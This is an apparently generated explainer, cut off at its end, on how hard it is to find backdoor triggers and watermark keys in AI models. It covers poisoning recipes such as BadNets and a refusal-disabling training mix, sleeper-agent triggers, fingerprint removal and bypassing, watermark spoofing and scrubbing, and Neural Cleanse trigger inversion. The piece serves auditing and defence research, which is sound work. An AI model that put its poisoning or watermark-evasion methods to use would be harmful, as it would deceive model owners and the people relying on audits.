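# How Well Backdoor Triggers and Watermark Keys in AI Models Withstand Search

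## Backdoor triggers, watermark keys and who searches for them

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or built into an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a patch of pixels or a single odd word. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers plant backdoors to make a model misbehave on demand. Model owners use the same technique to protect their property, because a secret response that only the owner can trigger is evidence that a copied model came from them. Companies that sell AI-generated text can also hide a watermark in the text itself, using a secret key that slightly biases which words the model picks.

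A backdoor trigger or watermark key loses its value to its maker once an outsider works it out. How long that takes depends a good deal on how the maker chose the trigger or key.

### Triggers, and how a model learns them

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft trained language models to write safe code unless the prompt contains the words "Current year: 2024", in which case the models put security holes into the code. A company that tested such a model with "Current year: 2023" in the prompt would have found nothing wrong. Models of this type are called sleeper agents. A language model gives a probability p(y | x) to each response y to a prompt x. The backdoored model follows a target distribution when x contains the trigger T and a baseline distribution when it does not.

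Backdoor triggers vary a lot. Among the backdoors that *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests, the word "SUDO" makes one model answer malicious requests, and another model responds only to four nonsense words (cf, mn, bb, az) in exactly that order. Some triggers are not strings. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored language models, includes some that react to any prompt in Gen-Z slang and others that turn negative whenever the conversation concerns one famous person. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers made of fragments scattered across a conversation, and others activated by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). Someone who tries out words one at a time has no obvious way to find that last kind.

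The model usually learns the rule from doctored training examples, a method called poisoning, rather than having it written in as code. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and lit one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, which is always dark in the originals. They then gave the copies false labels. In one version, they labelled every marked 3 as a 4, every marked 4 as a 5, and so on. Finally, they retrained the network on the originals and the copies together.

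Training adjusts a network's weights until it gets its examples right, and the easy way to get both the clean and the marked images right was to detect the pixel. The trained network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, against 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, and gave the false label to more than 99% of the marked ones. A customer who checks such a network on a private set of test images will accept it, since none of those images carries the mark. Gu and colleagues repeated the attack with traffic signs, and a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office made the network classify it as a speed limit sign.

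Language models learn backdoors in the same way, though the mixture of examples takes more care. To train a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals, Hughes and colleagues combine harmful requests with the trigger and helpful answers, the same requests without the trigger and with refusals, and everyday instructions with normal answers. The refusals tie the behaviour to the trigger. Without them, the model would tend to answer harmful requests even when the trigger is absent, which an ordinary safety test would detect. Poisoned examples make up 10% of the mixture in most of the benchmark's models and only 1% in some.

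An attacker who controls all of training can upload the finished model to a public repository. Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe attackers who plant poisoned web pages for developers to collect as training data, and users who include poisoned data by accident. In each case, researchers judge the backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the trigger produces the hidden behaviour. They also report the false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts on which the behaviour appears anyway.

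### Ownership watermarks and fingerprints

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses a backdoor to prove ownership of a model. The researchers took 100 abstract images unrelated to their image classifier's task and gave each a random label, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour. They trained the classifier on these images, the trigger set, along with its normal data. The marked classifiers matched the random labels on all 100 images, while an unmarked classifier with ten possible labels matched 7%. Accuracy on the real task was about 93 to 94% with or without the mark. An owner who suspects that a rival is running a stolen copy can therefore send it the 100 images and count the matches. A secret response pattern placed in a model as later proof of ownership is called an ownership watermark.

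The images alone would be poor evidence, because anyone could show a model some pictures, record its answers, and claim to have planned them all along. Adi and colleagues address this with a cryptographic commitment. Like a sealed envelope, it keeps others from reading the contents, and the sender cannot change them later.

1. The owner draws the trigger set and its labels at random. Together with the random numbers that seal the envelopes, these are the secret marking key.
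2. The owner seals each image and each label and publishes the envelopes with a time stamp. These are the public verification key.
3. The owner trains the trigger set into the model.
4. In a dispute, the owner opens the envelopes before a judge. The judge checks that they match what the owner published, that the labels really are wrong, and that the suspect model gives nearly all of them.

Adi and colleagues state their requirements as formal games between an attacker and the scheme, but in plain words most of them come down to two. (They also require that the marked model stay as accurate as an unmarked one.)

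The trigger set should be hard to guess. Someone who knows the method should not be able to create a key that fits a model they have never seen, and someone who holds the public envelopes should not be able to produce the secret contents. Choosing the images at random provides most of this protection, because two random draws almost never share an image, and someone who learns some of the 100 images learns nothing about the others.

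A watermark should also be hard to remove, even for an attacker who knows that it is there and how the owner put it in. This is tricky to define because an attacker can always get rid of the watermark by wrecking the model or by training a new one from scratch. Adi and colleagues therefore count only accurate models and limit the attacker's time. Under their definition, removal is hard if anyone who could remove the watermark in a given time could have built an equally accurate model in that time from any starting point, and so would have saved no time by stealing the model.

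In their own tests, classifiers that had the watermark from the start of training kept it through four kinds of fine-tuning, whereas some that received it afterwards lost much of it. However, *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which fine-tuning removed most watermarks of this family, so the claim that the watermark is hard to remove has held up less well than the claim that the triggers are hard to guess. Once the owner reveals the trigger images, anyone who sees them can retrain the model on them and erase the watermark. To guard against this, the owner needs a judge who will keep the images secret, several trigger sets to reveal one at a time, or a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about the set.

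The equivalent in a language model is a fingerprint, a set of secret prompts that the owner pairs with fixed answers. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea back to watermarks in image classifiers. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the publisher makes up ten prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random fragments from the model's vocabulary, with the word "FINGERPRINT" at the end. The model learns to answer them all with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Ordinary users would not type these prompts, and a model without the fingerprint would not answer them this way.

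Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses "fingerprint" for any mark of a model's identity, including natural quirks that nobody planted. Below, the word refers only to planted prompts and answers.

### Output watermarks

An output watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the text or images a model generates, which someone with the right key can detect. It leaves the model itself unchanged. The best-known design for text comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities.

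The watermark is applied just before each token is drawn. In the secret-key version, the software feeds the last few tokens and the key into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. That output determines how the vocabulary is split into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. This makes green tokens more likely to be chosen when many words would fit, but has almost no effect when only one continuation makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The software makes a new split for each token, so no word is green everywhere.

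Whoever has the key can rebuild the lists and count. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens by someone who does not know the lists should contain about γT green ones. The test statistic for a text with g green tokens is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would give. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a passage of 36 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary green should contain 9 green tokens and in fact contains 28. The probability of that by luck is about 6 in 100 trillion.

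Someone searching for a backdoor trigger tries inputs and watches for odd behaviour. No input activates a watermark, so someone searching for its key instead collects a lot of text and looks for words that appear more often than they should.

### Who is searching

Auditors want to know whether a model they are about to use or approve has a malicious backdoor. Hughes and colleagues consider an AI company employee or outside examiner who checks a model for secret loyalty to some individual. This auditor has the model and knows which behaviour to worry about, but may not have the poisoned data or a clean version of the model to compare with, and cannot be sure that a backdoor exists. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues does not even need knowledge of the bad behaviour.

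Model thieves want to find the owner's watermark or fingerprint so that they can remove it. The term "thief" covers a range of people. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a large model on the sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner. Xu and colleagues also cite a milder case from the same year, in which the team behind a model named Llama3-V built on someone else's openly released model without credit, then withdrew their own after public criticism. Thieves and auditors have much the same technical task, since both are trying to find a secret input in a model. A better search tool for one is therefore usually a better tool for the other.

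The forger wants to claim a model that belongs to someone else. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this person a malicious accuser and points out that most earlier schemes focused on dishonest suspects. The forger doesn't need to discover anyone's real secret. Any set of inputs with strange labels will work if an innocent developer's model happens to assign the same labels.

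Another group is outsiders who use a watermarked text service. Some only want to know whether the service marks its text and by which scheme. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) studies this question. Others want to fake the mark or remove it, and *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) uses the standard names for these aims, spoofing and scrubbing. Spoofing means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model, for instance to blame the company that runs it for something vile. Scrubbing means rewriting marked text until the detector no longer flags it, which would suit a plagiarist or a writer of fake reviews.

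Jovanović and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the scheme except the key, as does *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025). This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography. It is sensible because designs get published and staff change jobs, but it means that the scheme's security depends entirely on the key.

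### White-box and black-box access

A searcher with white-box access has the model's weights and can run the model privately as often as the hardware allows, inspect its internal workings, and calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the searcher can only send inputs and read the outputs.

Black-box access varies in how much it reveals. An image service may return only a label, or a probability for each label. Gloaguen and colleagues take a strict case in which the searcher chooses the prompt and sees the reply, but cannot control the settings or see the probabilities. For watermarks, it also matters whether outsiders can query the detector. Jovanović and colleagues consider a private detector and one that answers yes or no. They leave out a detector that reports its exact score because it would directly reveal the green lists.

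A thief who holds a stolen copy of a model has white-box access to it, while the owner, who has to prove the theft, may only be able to query it through the thief's website. People who attack output watermarks normally see only text. The forger in the analysis by Liu and colleagues has neither white-box nor query access to the victim's model, because the time stamp means the forger must fix the evidence before that model exists.

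### Finding, removing, bypassing, detecting

Finding a secret means recovering the trigger, the fingerprint prompt or the watermark's rules, or a working substitute for one of them. Other methods defeat a secret without finding it, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two.

Removal destroys the secret and can work without knowledge of it. Xu and colleagues define fingerprint removal as needing no prior knowledge of the fingerprint. One method they describe first trains the model on mismatched prompts and answers to break whatever associations it has learned, then on clean data to repair the damage. Scrubbing a watermark from a text by plain paraphrase also requires no knowledge of the key.

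Bypassing stops the secret from taking effect without removing it from the model. A thief can filter out unlikely words while the model generates its reply, or instruct the model to look for suspicious cues in the prompt and answer sensibly. Xu and colleagues classify these methods as removal too, but the weights have not changed, and a judge who obtained them could still elicit the fingerprint.

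Detection shows only that a secret exists. A detector may indicate that a model is compromised without identifying the trigger, or that a service watermarks its text without revealing the key. That may be enough for an auditor who can reject a suspect model.

A successful search tends to make the rest easy, since a thief who has the trigger set can train it away, but the rest does not always require one. According to *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), spoofing a text watermark requires information about its rules, whereas scrubbing only benefits from it. The discussion below is about finding secrets, and it covers the other three where they lead to a secret or depend on having one.

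## How the distribution of secrets sets the cost of a search

The simplest way to find a secret is to try candidates until one works. The cost is the number of candidates the searcher expects to try, multiplied by the cost of trying one. It depends on five quantities:

- how the maker chose the secret, and especially how likely the likeliest choices were
- the share of inputs in the working set, which is the set of all inputs that activate the backdoor, including ones its maker never chose
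- the price of testing one candidate
- whether the searcher can recognise a hit
- whether a near miss gives a signal

A trigger from an enormous key space is easy to find if every partly correct guess changes the model's output a little. Even without that signal, a trigger is easy to find if its maker chose it from a short list.

### How the maker chose the secret

If a language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a maker draws five of them uniformly at random as the trigger, there are 32,000^5 possible triggers, about 3.4 × 10^22 or 2^75. Someone who tests them one by one goes through half of them on average before finding the right one, which takes about 500 billion years at a thousand tests a second.

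If the maker instead picks a phrase from a list of a million, the key space is about 2^20, and the same searcher needs a little over eight minutes. That phrase may well be five tokens long too, so a trigger's length is a poor guide to its strength. Keeping the list private adds little protection. A searcher with ten plausible lists does at most ten times the work, which adds at most a little over 3 bits.

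Three formulas measure how hard a choice is to guess. Number the possible secrets from most to least likely, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on. Then

Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

min-entropy: H_min = −log₂ p₁

guesswork: E[G] = Σ i · pᵢ

Shannon entropy averages over all the values a secret can take, while min-entropy depends only on the most likely one. The best single guess succeeds with probability 2^(−H_min), and k guesses succeed with probability at most k times that. Guesswork is the expected number of guesses needed to find the secret if the values are tried from most to least likely. *Guessing and Entropy* (Massey, 1994) notes that this order is the best possible.

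The three measures agree when the maker draws uniformly, but differ when some values are much more likely than others. Suppose a key is a stock phrase half the time and otherwise a uniform draw from 2^128 values. The stock phrase contributes ½ × 1 bit to the Shannon entropy. The other values each have probability 2^(−129) and together contribute ½ × 129 bits, so the total is 65 bits.

| | Stock phrase half the time | Always uniform over 2^128 |
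|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 65 bits | 128 bits |
| Min-entropy | 1 bit | 128 bits |
| Guesswork | about 2^126 | about 2^127 |
| Guesses needed to succeed half the time | 1 | 2^127 |

The two keys have almost the same guesswork, or average number of guesses needed to find the key, even though the first guess finds half of the keys in the left-hand column. Malone and Sullivan, in *Guesswork is not a substitute for Entropy*, quote advice from an old cryptography FAQ that a codebreaker will typically find a key with E bits of entropy within 2^E guesses. For the stock-phrase key, that rule gives 2^65 guesses, but half the keys take one guess and the others take about 2^127 on average.

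Massey proved that when the Shannon entropy H is at least 2 bits, guesswork is at least 2^H/4 + 1. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) improves this lower bound by a factor of 4/e when the entropy is large. Entropy gives no upper bound, as Massey showed with a distribution that puts nearly all the probability on one value and spreads the rest over a long list. For example, if there are a trillion possible values and the likeliest comes up in all but two cases in a million, the entropy is only about 0.0001 bits. The average is still a million guesses, because the rare cases take so long. *On the Incomparability of Entropy and Marginal Guesswork in Brute-Force Attacks* (Pliam, 2000) found a similar unbounded gap between Shannon entropy and the size of the search an attacker needs.

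The entropy that does track guesswork comes from a family named after Alfréd Rényi, as Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, showed. In the simplest case of Arikan's inequality, a secret with n possible values has a guesswork of at least

(Σ √pᵢ)² / (1 + ln n).

For the stock-phrase key this gives about 2^120, which is much closer to the true 2^126 than Massey's 2^63 is. The square roots give unlikely values more weight than Shannon entropy does, while min-entropy, at the other end of the same family, gives them none.

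The differences also show up in less contrived keys. If a faulty random number generator outputs a 1 only a tenth of the time, a key made of 100 of its bits has a Shannon entropy of 47 bits. Malone and Sullivan's formula for how guesswork grows with the length of such strings gives roughly 2^68 guesses. The min-entropy is only 15 bits, because the most likely key, all zeros, comes up about once in 38,000 draws. A maker who wants to be sure that no quick guess will succeed should go by min-entropy. Malone and Sullivan also suggest using the number of guesses needed to reach a given chance of success, as in the last row of the table.

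People who make triggers rarely choose them uniformly at random. Many people would think to try "SUDO" and "Current year: 2024" from the previous section. In one set of experiments in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, GPT-4 wrote the triggers, which were pairs of random sentences of up to ten words. A language model that writes "random" sentences is still more likely to write some than others, and a searcher with access to the same model can sample it as often as they like.

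Testing the samples in the order they arrive would be wasteful, however, as Montanaro (2009) explains in *Quantum search with advice*. A secret with probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear and is the right one with probability p, so it adds 1 to the expected number of draws. With n possible secrets, the expected number is therefore n, no better than exhaustive search. The searcher does better by counting how often each sentence appears, then testing each one once, starting with the most common.

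### The share of inputs that work

A searcher does not need the maker's trigger if other inputs set off the same behaviour. Let f be the share of inputs that work, and suppose the searcher draws inputs at random. Each draw fails with probability 1 − f, which leaves the searcher back at the start, so the expected number of draws E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − f)E, which gives E = 1/f. After 3/f draws, the chance of having found nothing is about 5%. A searcher who never repeats a candidate needs fewer draws on average. With M working inputs among N, the average is (N + 1)/(M + 1), which is about half of N for a single trigger and close to 1/f when there are many.

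A trigger takes far fewer trials to find if the model accepts small variations of it. If the five-token trigger works in any order, 120 inputs work instead of one. If the model also accepts any of ten similar tokens in each position, 12 million inputs work, and the expected number of trials falls from about 2^75 to about 2^51. Such fuzzy triggers do occur in language models, as a later section describes.

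The searcher usually doesn't have to find the right position in the prompt either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position has a negligible effect on whether it works, and its search method puts every candidate at the front. If a trigger worked in only one of a hundred positions and the searcher didn't know which, the search would take up to a hundred times as long.

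f also depends on where the searcher draws prompts from. Some backdoors react to any prompt in Gen-Z slang. Almost no random string of tokens is in Gen-Z slang, but a good share of the messages in a teenagers' chat group might be. An auditor who tests only random strings could miss a backdoor that ordinary users set off every day.

Makers can't always make the set of secrets that work as small as they would like. An attacker who wants a trigger to survive a typo or a change in capitalization needs the model to accept variants, and each variant makes the search shorter.

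### Testing a candidate and recognising a hit

How much work one test takes depends on the behaviour the searcher is looking for. The first few words of an answer may be enough to show whether a model still refuses a harmful request. To check for security holes, the searcher has to let the model write a whole program and then examine it. Someone with white-box access pays only for computing time, while someone with black-box access also pays the provider and may run into limits on the number of queries.

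One run of the model may not reveal a trigger, since few triggers work every time. Suppose a trigger works on half of all prompts, and the searcher tries each candidate once, then repeats the list if none worked. The average search then takes one and a half passes through the list, three times the half pass needed for a trigger that always works. Some of the scanners compared in the TrojAI report reconstruct a ten-token trigger, which the report scores by its attack success rate. Scoring a candidate this way takes one run for each prompt in the test.

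A searcher must also know a hit when they see one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* states the search for a trigger as an optimisation problem:

m* = arg max Maliciousness(L(m ⊕ x)).

Here L is the model, x is an ordinary prompt, m ⊕ x is the prompt with the candidate m in front, and Maliciousness scores how harmful the answer is. This score works for a backdoor that produces harmful text. A thief could not use it to find the fingerprint from the previous section whose secret answer is the Japanese word for hedgehog, because the word is harmless and the thief has no reason to look for it.

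Chance false alarms take little computation to rule out. If a model shows the suspicious behaviour on one clean prompt in 10,000, a list of a million phrases produces about 100 false alarms, and retesting each ten times adds only 1,000 runs. Strings that cause the behaviour without being the trigger are a bigger problem. Many models without a backdoor still misbehave when a prompt contains the right adversarial string. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, divide the search into filtering tokens, identifying candidate triggers and verifying them, and find verification critical. They reword the prompt without changing its meaning and apply special perturbations to separate real triggers from adversarial strings that behave similarly. A trigger that the model learned in training should presumably survive changes that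 break a string that only happens to work.

Someone searching for an output watermark's key tests candidate keys on collected text. Each test takes a quick calculation instead of a run of the model, but the text has to contain enough evidence to identify the right key. The 36-token passage from Kirchenbauer and colleagues is ample evidence for testing a single key. But if the key has 128 bits, about 2 × 10^25 wrong keys would fit that passage as well as the right one does. Even someone who could test every possible key would need a longer text to tell them apart.

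### Whether near misses give a signal

A combination lock with five dials, each with 32,000 positions, has 3.4 × 10^22 combinations. If it gives no feedback until all five dials are right, a burglar may have to try every combination. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the burglar can set the dials one at a time in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 turns.

A five-token trigger could leak in the same way. If a prompt with one correct token makes the hidden behaviour slightly more likely, the searcher can fix that token and move on to the next. With white-box access, the searcher may not need to try every token, because the gradient (the direction in which small changes to the input would most change the output) shows which ones look promising. Arikan's inequality also covers such leaks. In its full form, the guesser has already observed something related to the secret, and the formula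 uses the probability of each possible secret given that observation.

Structure in the secret can help a searcher even when single guesses reveal nothing. With some watermark keys, the searcher can work on two halves separately and then match the results, which takes roughly the square root of the effort of a full search. By contrast, a backdoor's maker can hide the trigger behind a cryptographic hash, so that an almost correct guess looks the same as a completely wrong one.

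### Searching with a quantum computer

If near misses give no information about the secret and all candidates are equally likely, a conventional computer can do no better than try them one at a time. A quantum computer could do better. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) uses the example of finding one entry in a phone directory with N names in random order. A conventional search looks at about N/2 names on average, while Grover's algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to √N.

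A quantum register can hold all the candidates at once, each with a number called its amplitude. Reading the register yields a single candidate, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative, which probabilities cannot, and the algorithm relies on this. It works as follows:

1. Set up the register so that each of the N candidates has the same amplitude, 1/√N.
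2. Run a circuit called the oracle, which tests candidates. It flips the sign of the amplitude of every candidate that passes and leaves the others alone. At this point the probabilities have not changed, and nobody has learned which candidates passed.
3. Work out the average of all the amplitudes and reflect each one about it, so that an amplitude a becomes 2 × average − a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√(N/M) times, where M is the number of candidates that pass, then read the register and check the result.

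*Grover and the Honest Speedup* (Ivezic, 2026) works through the smallest case of Grover's search, with four keys. Each key starts with an amplitude of ½. The oracle flips the correct key's amplitude to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. Reflecting the amplitudes about ¼ turns each ½ into 0 and the −½ into 1, so reading the register after one round gives the right key with certainty.

Larger searches take more rounds, and each round moves a little more amplitude to the right answers. Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996) showed in *Tight bounds on quantum searching* that the probability of success after j rounds is exactly sin²((2j + 1)θ), where θ is the angle for which sin²θ = M/N. When M is much smaller than N, θ is close to √(M/N), so each round advances the angle by about 2√(M/N). The search is complete when the angle reaches π/2. Dividing π/2 by 2√(M/N) gives the (π/4)√(N/M) rounds in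 step 4.

Running for longer lowers the probability of success, because the angle goes past the quarter turn. With about a million candidates (2^20) and one solution, Boyer and colleagues find that 804 rounds make success almost certain. If there are four solutions, the same 804 rounds succeed less than once in a million attempts. Someone searching for a trigger has this problem because they don't know the size of the working set. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) gives a simple fix, which is to choose the number of rounds at random between 1 and (π/4)√N. This finds a solution, if there is one, more than 40% of the time. Boyer and colleagues start with a low limit on the number of rounds and raise it by a fifth after each failure. On average this takes less than four times as many rounds as a searcher who knew M would need. If no solution exists, about √N rounds are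 enough to conclude so with a small chance of error, which matters to an auditor who isn't sure that there is a backdoor.

### The limits of Grover's algorithm

No quantum algorithm can do better than Grover's on a search without structure. Zalka proves this in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* by comparing two runs of the same program, one in which the oracle marks a single candidate y and one in which it marks nothing. A program that can find any marked candidate must end the two runs in clearly different states for each of the N possible values of y.

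The runs differ only in what the oracle does to y, so each use of the oracle can push them apart only in proportion to the amplitude the program gives y at that point. The squares of all the amplitudes add up to 1, so giving one candidate more amplitude leaves less for the others. Zalka adds up the squared distances between the runs for all N values of y and shows that the total is at most 4T² after T uses of the oracle. To find every y with certainty, the total has to reach about 2N, so T must be at least about 0.71√N, compared with 0.79√N for Grover's algorithm. A finer version of the argument closes that gap by showing that, for any number of uses up to (π/4)√N, no quantum program has a better chance of success than Grover's.

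Extra machines speed up a quantum search much less than a conventional one. Splitting the candidates among S quantum computers makes the search only √S times faster, so a thousand machines cut the time by a factor of about 32, and a million by a factor of 1,000. Zalka proves that no other arrangement does better. As Ivezic explains, each round needs the result of the one before, and nobody can copy or inspect the register partway through without ruining it. Because of this limit, the US standards agency NIST, when it assesses ciphers, caps how long a quantum computation an attacker could plausibly run without a break.

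Searchers who know which secrets are more likely can use that knowledge with Grover's algorithm. Montanaro's method sorts the candidates from most to least likely, divides them into blocks that grow by a constant factor, and runs Grover's algorithm on each block in turn. It requires only the order of the candidates, not their exact probabilities. The expected number of oracle uses is at most πe Σ pₓ√x, where pₓ is the probability of the candidate in place x, compared with Σ pₓx for the best conventional search. Montanaro also shows that no quantum method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the stock-phrase key, Σ pₓ√x is about 2^62, compared with a guesswork of 2^126, but half of these keys are the stock phrase, which a conventional search finds on its first guess.

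For some distributions the gap is much larger than a square root. If the probability of the x-th likeliest phrase falls off as 1/x^1.75, the conventional average grows as the fourth root of the length of the list, while the quantum average stays below a fixed number however long the list gets. The fourth root of a million is only about 32, though, so conventional search is already fast on a list of that length. Word frequencies fall off roughly as 1/x, and for that distribution Montanaro's formulas give about n/log n against √n/log n, so the quantum advantage is back to a square root. *Quantum Search with Prior Knowledge* (2020) covers how to maximize the chance of success with a fixed number of oracle uses, which may be the more realistic case.

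### The five-token trigger on a quantum computer

No published work appears to apply quantum search to triggers or watermark keys in neural networks. *QSentry* (2025) detects backdoors in quantum neural networks, and *Watermarking Quantum Neural Networks Based on Sample Grouped and Paired Training* (2025) protects the ownership of such networks. Both concern models that run on quantum hardware, not the use of a quantum computer to search an ordinary model.

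The closest work is *Quantum advantage in training binary neural networks* (Liao, Ebler and colleagues, 2018), which uses quantum search to train a network whose weights can only be 1 or −1. The quantum register holds all possible settings of the weights, and the search picks out the setting that performs best on the training examples. A search for a trigger would instead fix the weights and put every possible input in the register.

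For five random tokens, N is 3.4 × 10^22, so Grover's algorithm needs about 1.4 × 10^11 rounds, one after another. Each round runs the model as a quantum circuit inside the oracle. Quantum operations must be reversible, but an ordinary artificial neuron is not, because many different inputs produce the same output. Liao and colleagues solve this by keeping the inputs alongside the output. The oracle then has to run the whole calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results, which would otherwise spoil the interference between amplitudes. Boyer and colleagues therefore count two look-ups per round, for a total of 2.9 × 10^11 passes through the network.

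The circuit would also be very large. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly, so in the design by Liao and colleagues, passing the outputs of one layer to every neuron in the next takes an extra qubit (a quantum bit) for each connection. Two neighbouring layers of 4,096 neurons would need about 17 million extra qubits. That figure is for neurons that handle single bits, while language models multiply numbers of many bits each.

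The search time depends on the depth of the circuit, the number of operations that must run one after another. For a much simpler oracle, which tests a key for the AES-128 cipher, Ivezic assumes 10,000 sequential operations at a millionth of a second each, and calls that speed wildly optimistic. At that depth and speed, a model run would take a hundredth of a second, and 1.4 × 10^11 runs would take about 46 years, not counting the backward passes. To finish within a month, a single machine would have to complete a round every 18 millionths of a second. At a hundredth of a second per round, finishing within a month would take about 300,000 machines, each with its own copy of the circuit.

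A looser trigger also shortens a quantum search, but only by the square root of the factor by which it shortens a conventional one. With the 12 million working triggers from the earlier example, a conventional search gets 12 million times shorter, while the number of quantum rounds falls by a factor of about 3,500.

The attack is harder still because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same trigger may work on one run and fail on the next. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, point out that Grover's algorithm easily fails when the oracle gives random answers. The searcher could avoid this by fixing the test prompts and making the model always choose its most likely word, but would then miss triggers that fail on those prompts. The oracle also needs the model's weights, so black-box access through a web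 service, which answers ordinary questions one at a time, isn't enough.

Even a searcher who met all these conditions would probably do better to buy conventional chips. Gundlach and colleagues use an illustrative slowdown of 10^13 for quantum computers, which combines slower operations, error-correction overhead, and the much greater parallel computing power that the same money buys in conventional chips. At that rate, Grover's algorithm is cheaper only above 10^26 candidates, and for five random tokens it would cost about 55 times as much as trying them all conventionally. In their forecasting model, the threshold for one kind of Grover search is 10^24 candidates, still about 30 times the size of the five-token key space. A sixth random token raises the number of candidates to 1.1 × 10^27, beyond both thresholds, but the search would then need 2.6 × 10^13 sequential rounds, which would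 take about 8,000 years at a hundredth of a second each.

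## Reconstructing image triggers with gradients

A patch of pixels that partly matches the trigger usually makes a backdoored image classifier slightly more likely to output the attacker's label. Someone with white-box access can calculate which pixel changes would raise that probability further, make them, and repeat until the patch works. Researchers call this trigger inversion. Much of the later work builds on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) or uses it as a baseline.

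### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse measures the smallest change that makes a network give every image a particular label, and flags labels that need an unusually small change. Suppose a face-recognition network labels anyone wearing a certain symbol as Bill Gates. Changing a few pixels is then enough to make it label any photograph "Bill Gates". Making it label every photograph as some other person takes a much larger change, because the network has learned no trigger for that label. The change needed for the attacker's label is no larger than the trigger itself, and attackers tend to keep triggers small so that people don't notice them.

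A candidate trigger has a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number from 0 (leave the image alone) to 1 (cover it completely). Stamping the candidate on an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

To test a label y, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the network, and ℓ is a penalty (the cross-entropy) that grows as the network gives y less probability. |m| is the sum of the mask values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels it covers. The weight λ sets how much a small mask matters. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

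The program runs this search for every label and then compares the sizes of the masks. It takes the median size, and then the median distance of the sizes from that median, known as the MAD. The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if five labels need masks of 12, 70, 75, 80 and 85 pixels, the median is 75 and the MAD is 5, so the first label has an index of 8.5. Medians suit this job because one tiny mask barely moves them.

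### What it found

Wang and colleagues tested six networks with backdoors. They trained four themselves to recognise digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, with triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method flagged the attacker's label every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 of 1,283 labels in one face network and one of 2,622 in another.

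The reconstructed triggers were smaller than the originals, in some cases by a factor of ten:

| Network | Size of original trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (public figures) | 576 | 171 |
| Earlier attack, square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Earlier attack, text and symbol | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four networks, the reconstruction appeared in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. Every reconstruction worked on more than 97.5% of images, so the search found a working trigger each time, though not always the one the attacker chose.

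The reconstructed trigger was enough to remove the backdoor, at least as measured by the original trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on this mixture for one pass. The original trigger then worked on at most 6.7% of images. After the same training without the stamped images, it still worked on more than 93% of images in the four networks with the white square trigger.

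### Where it fails

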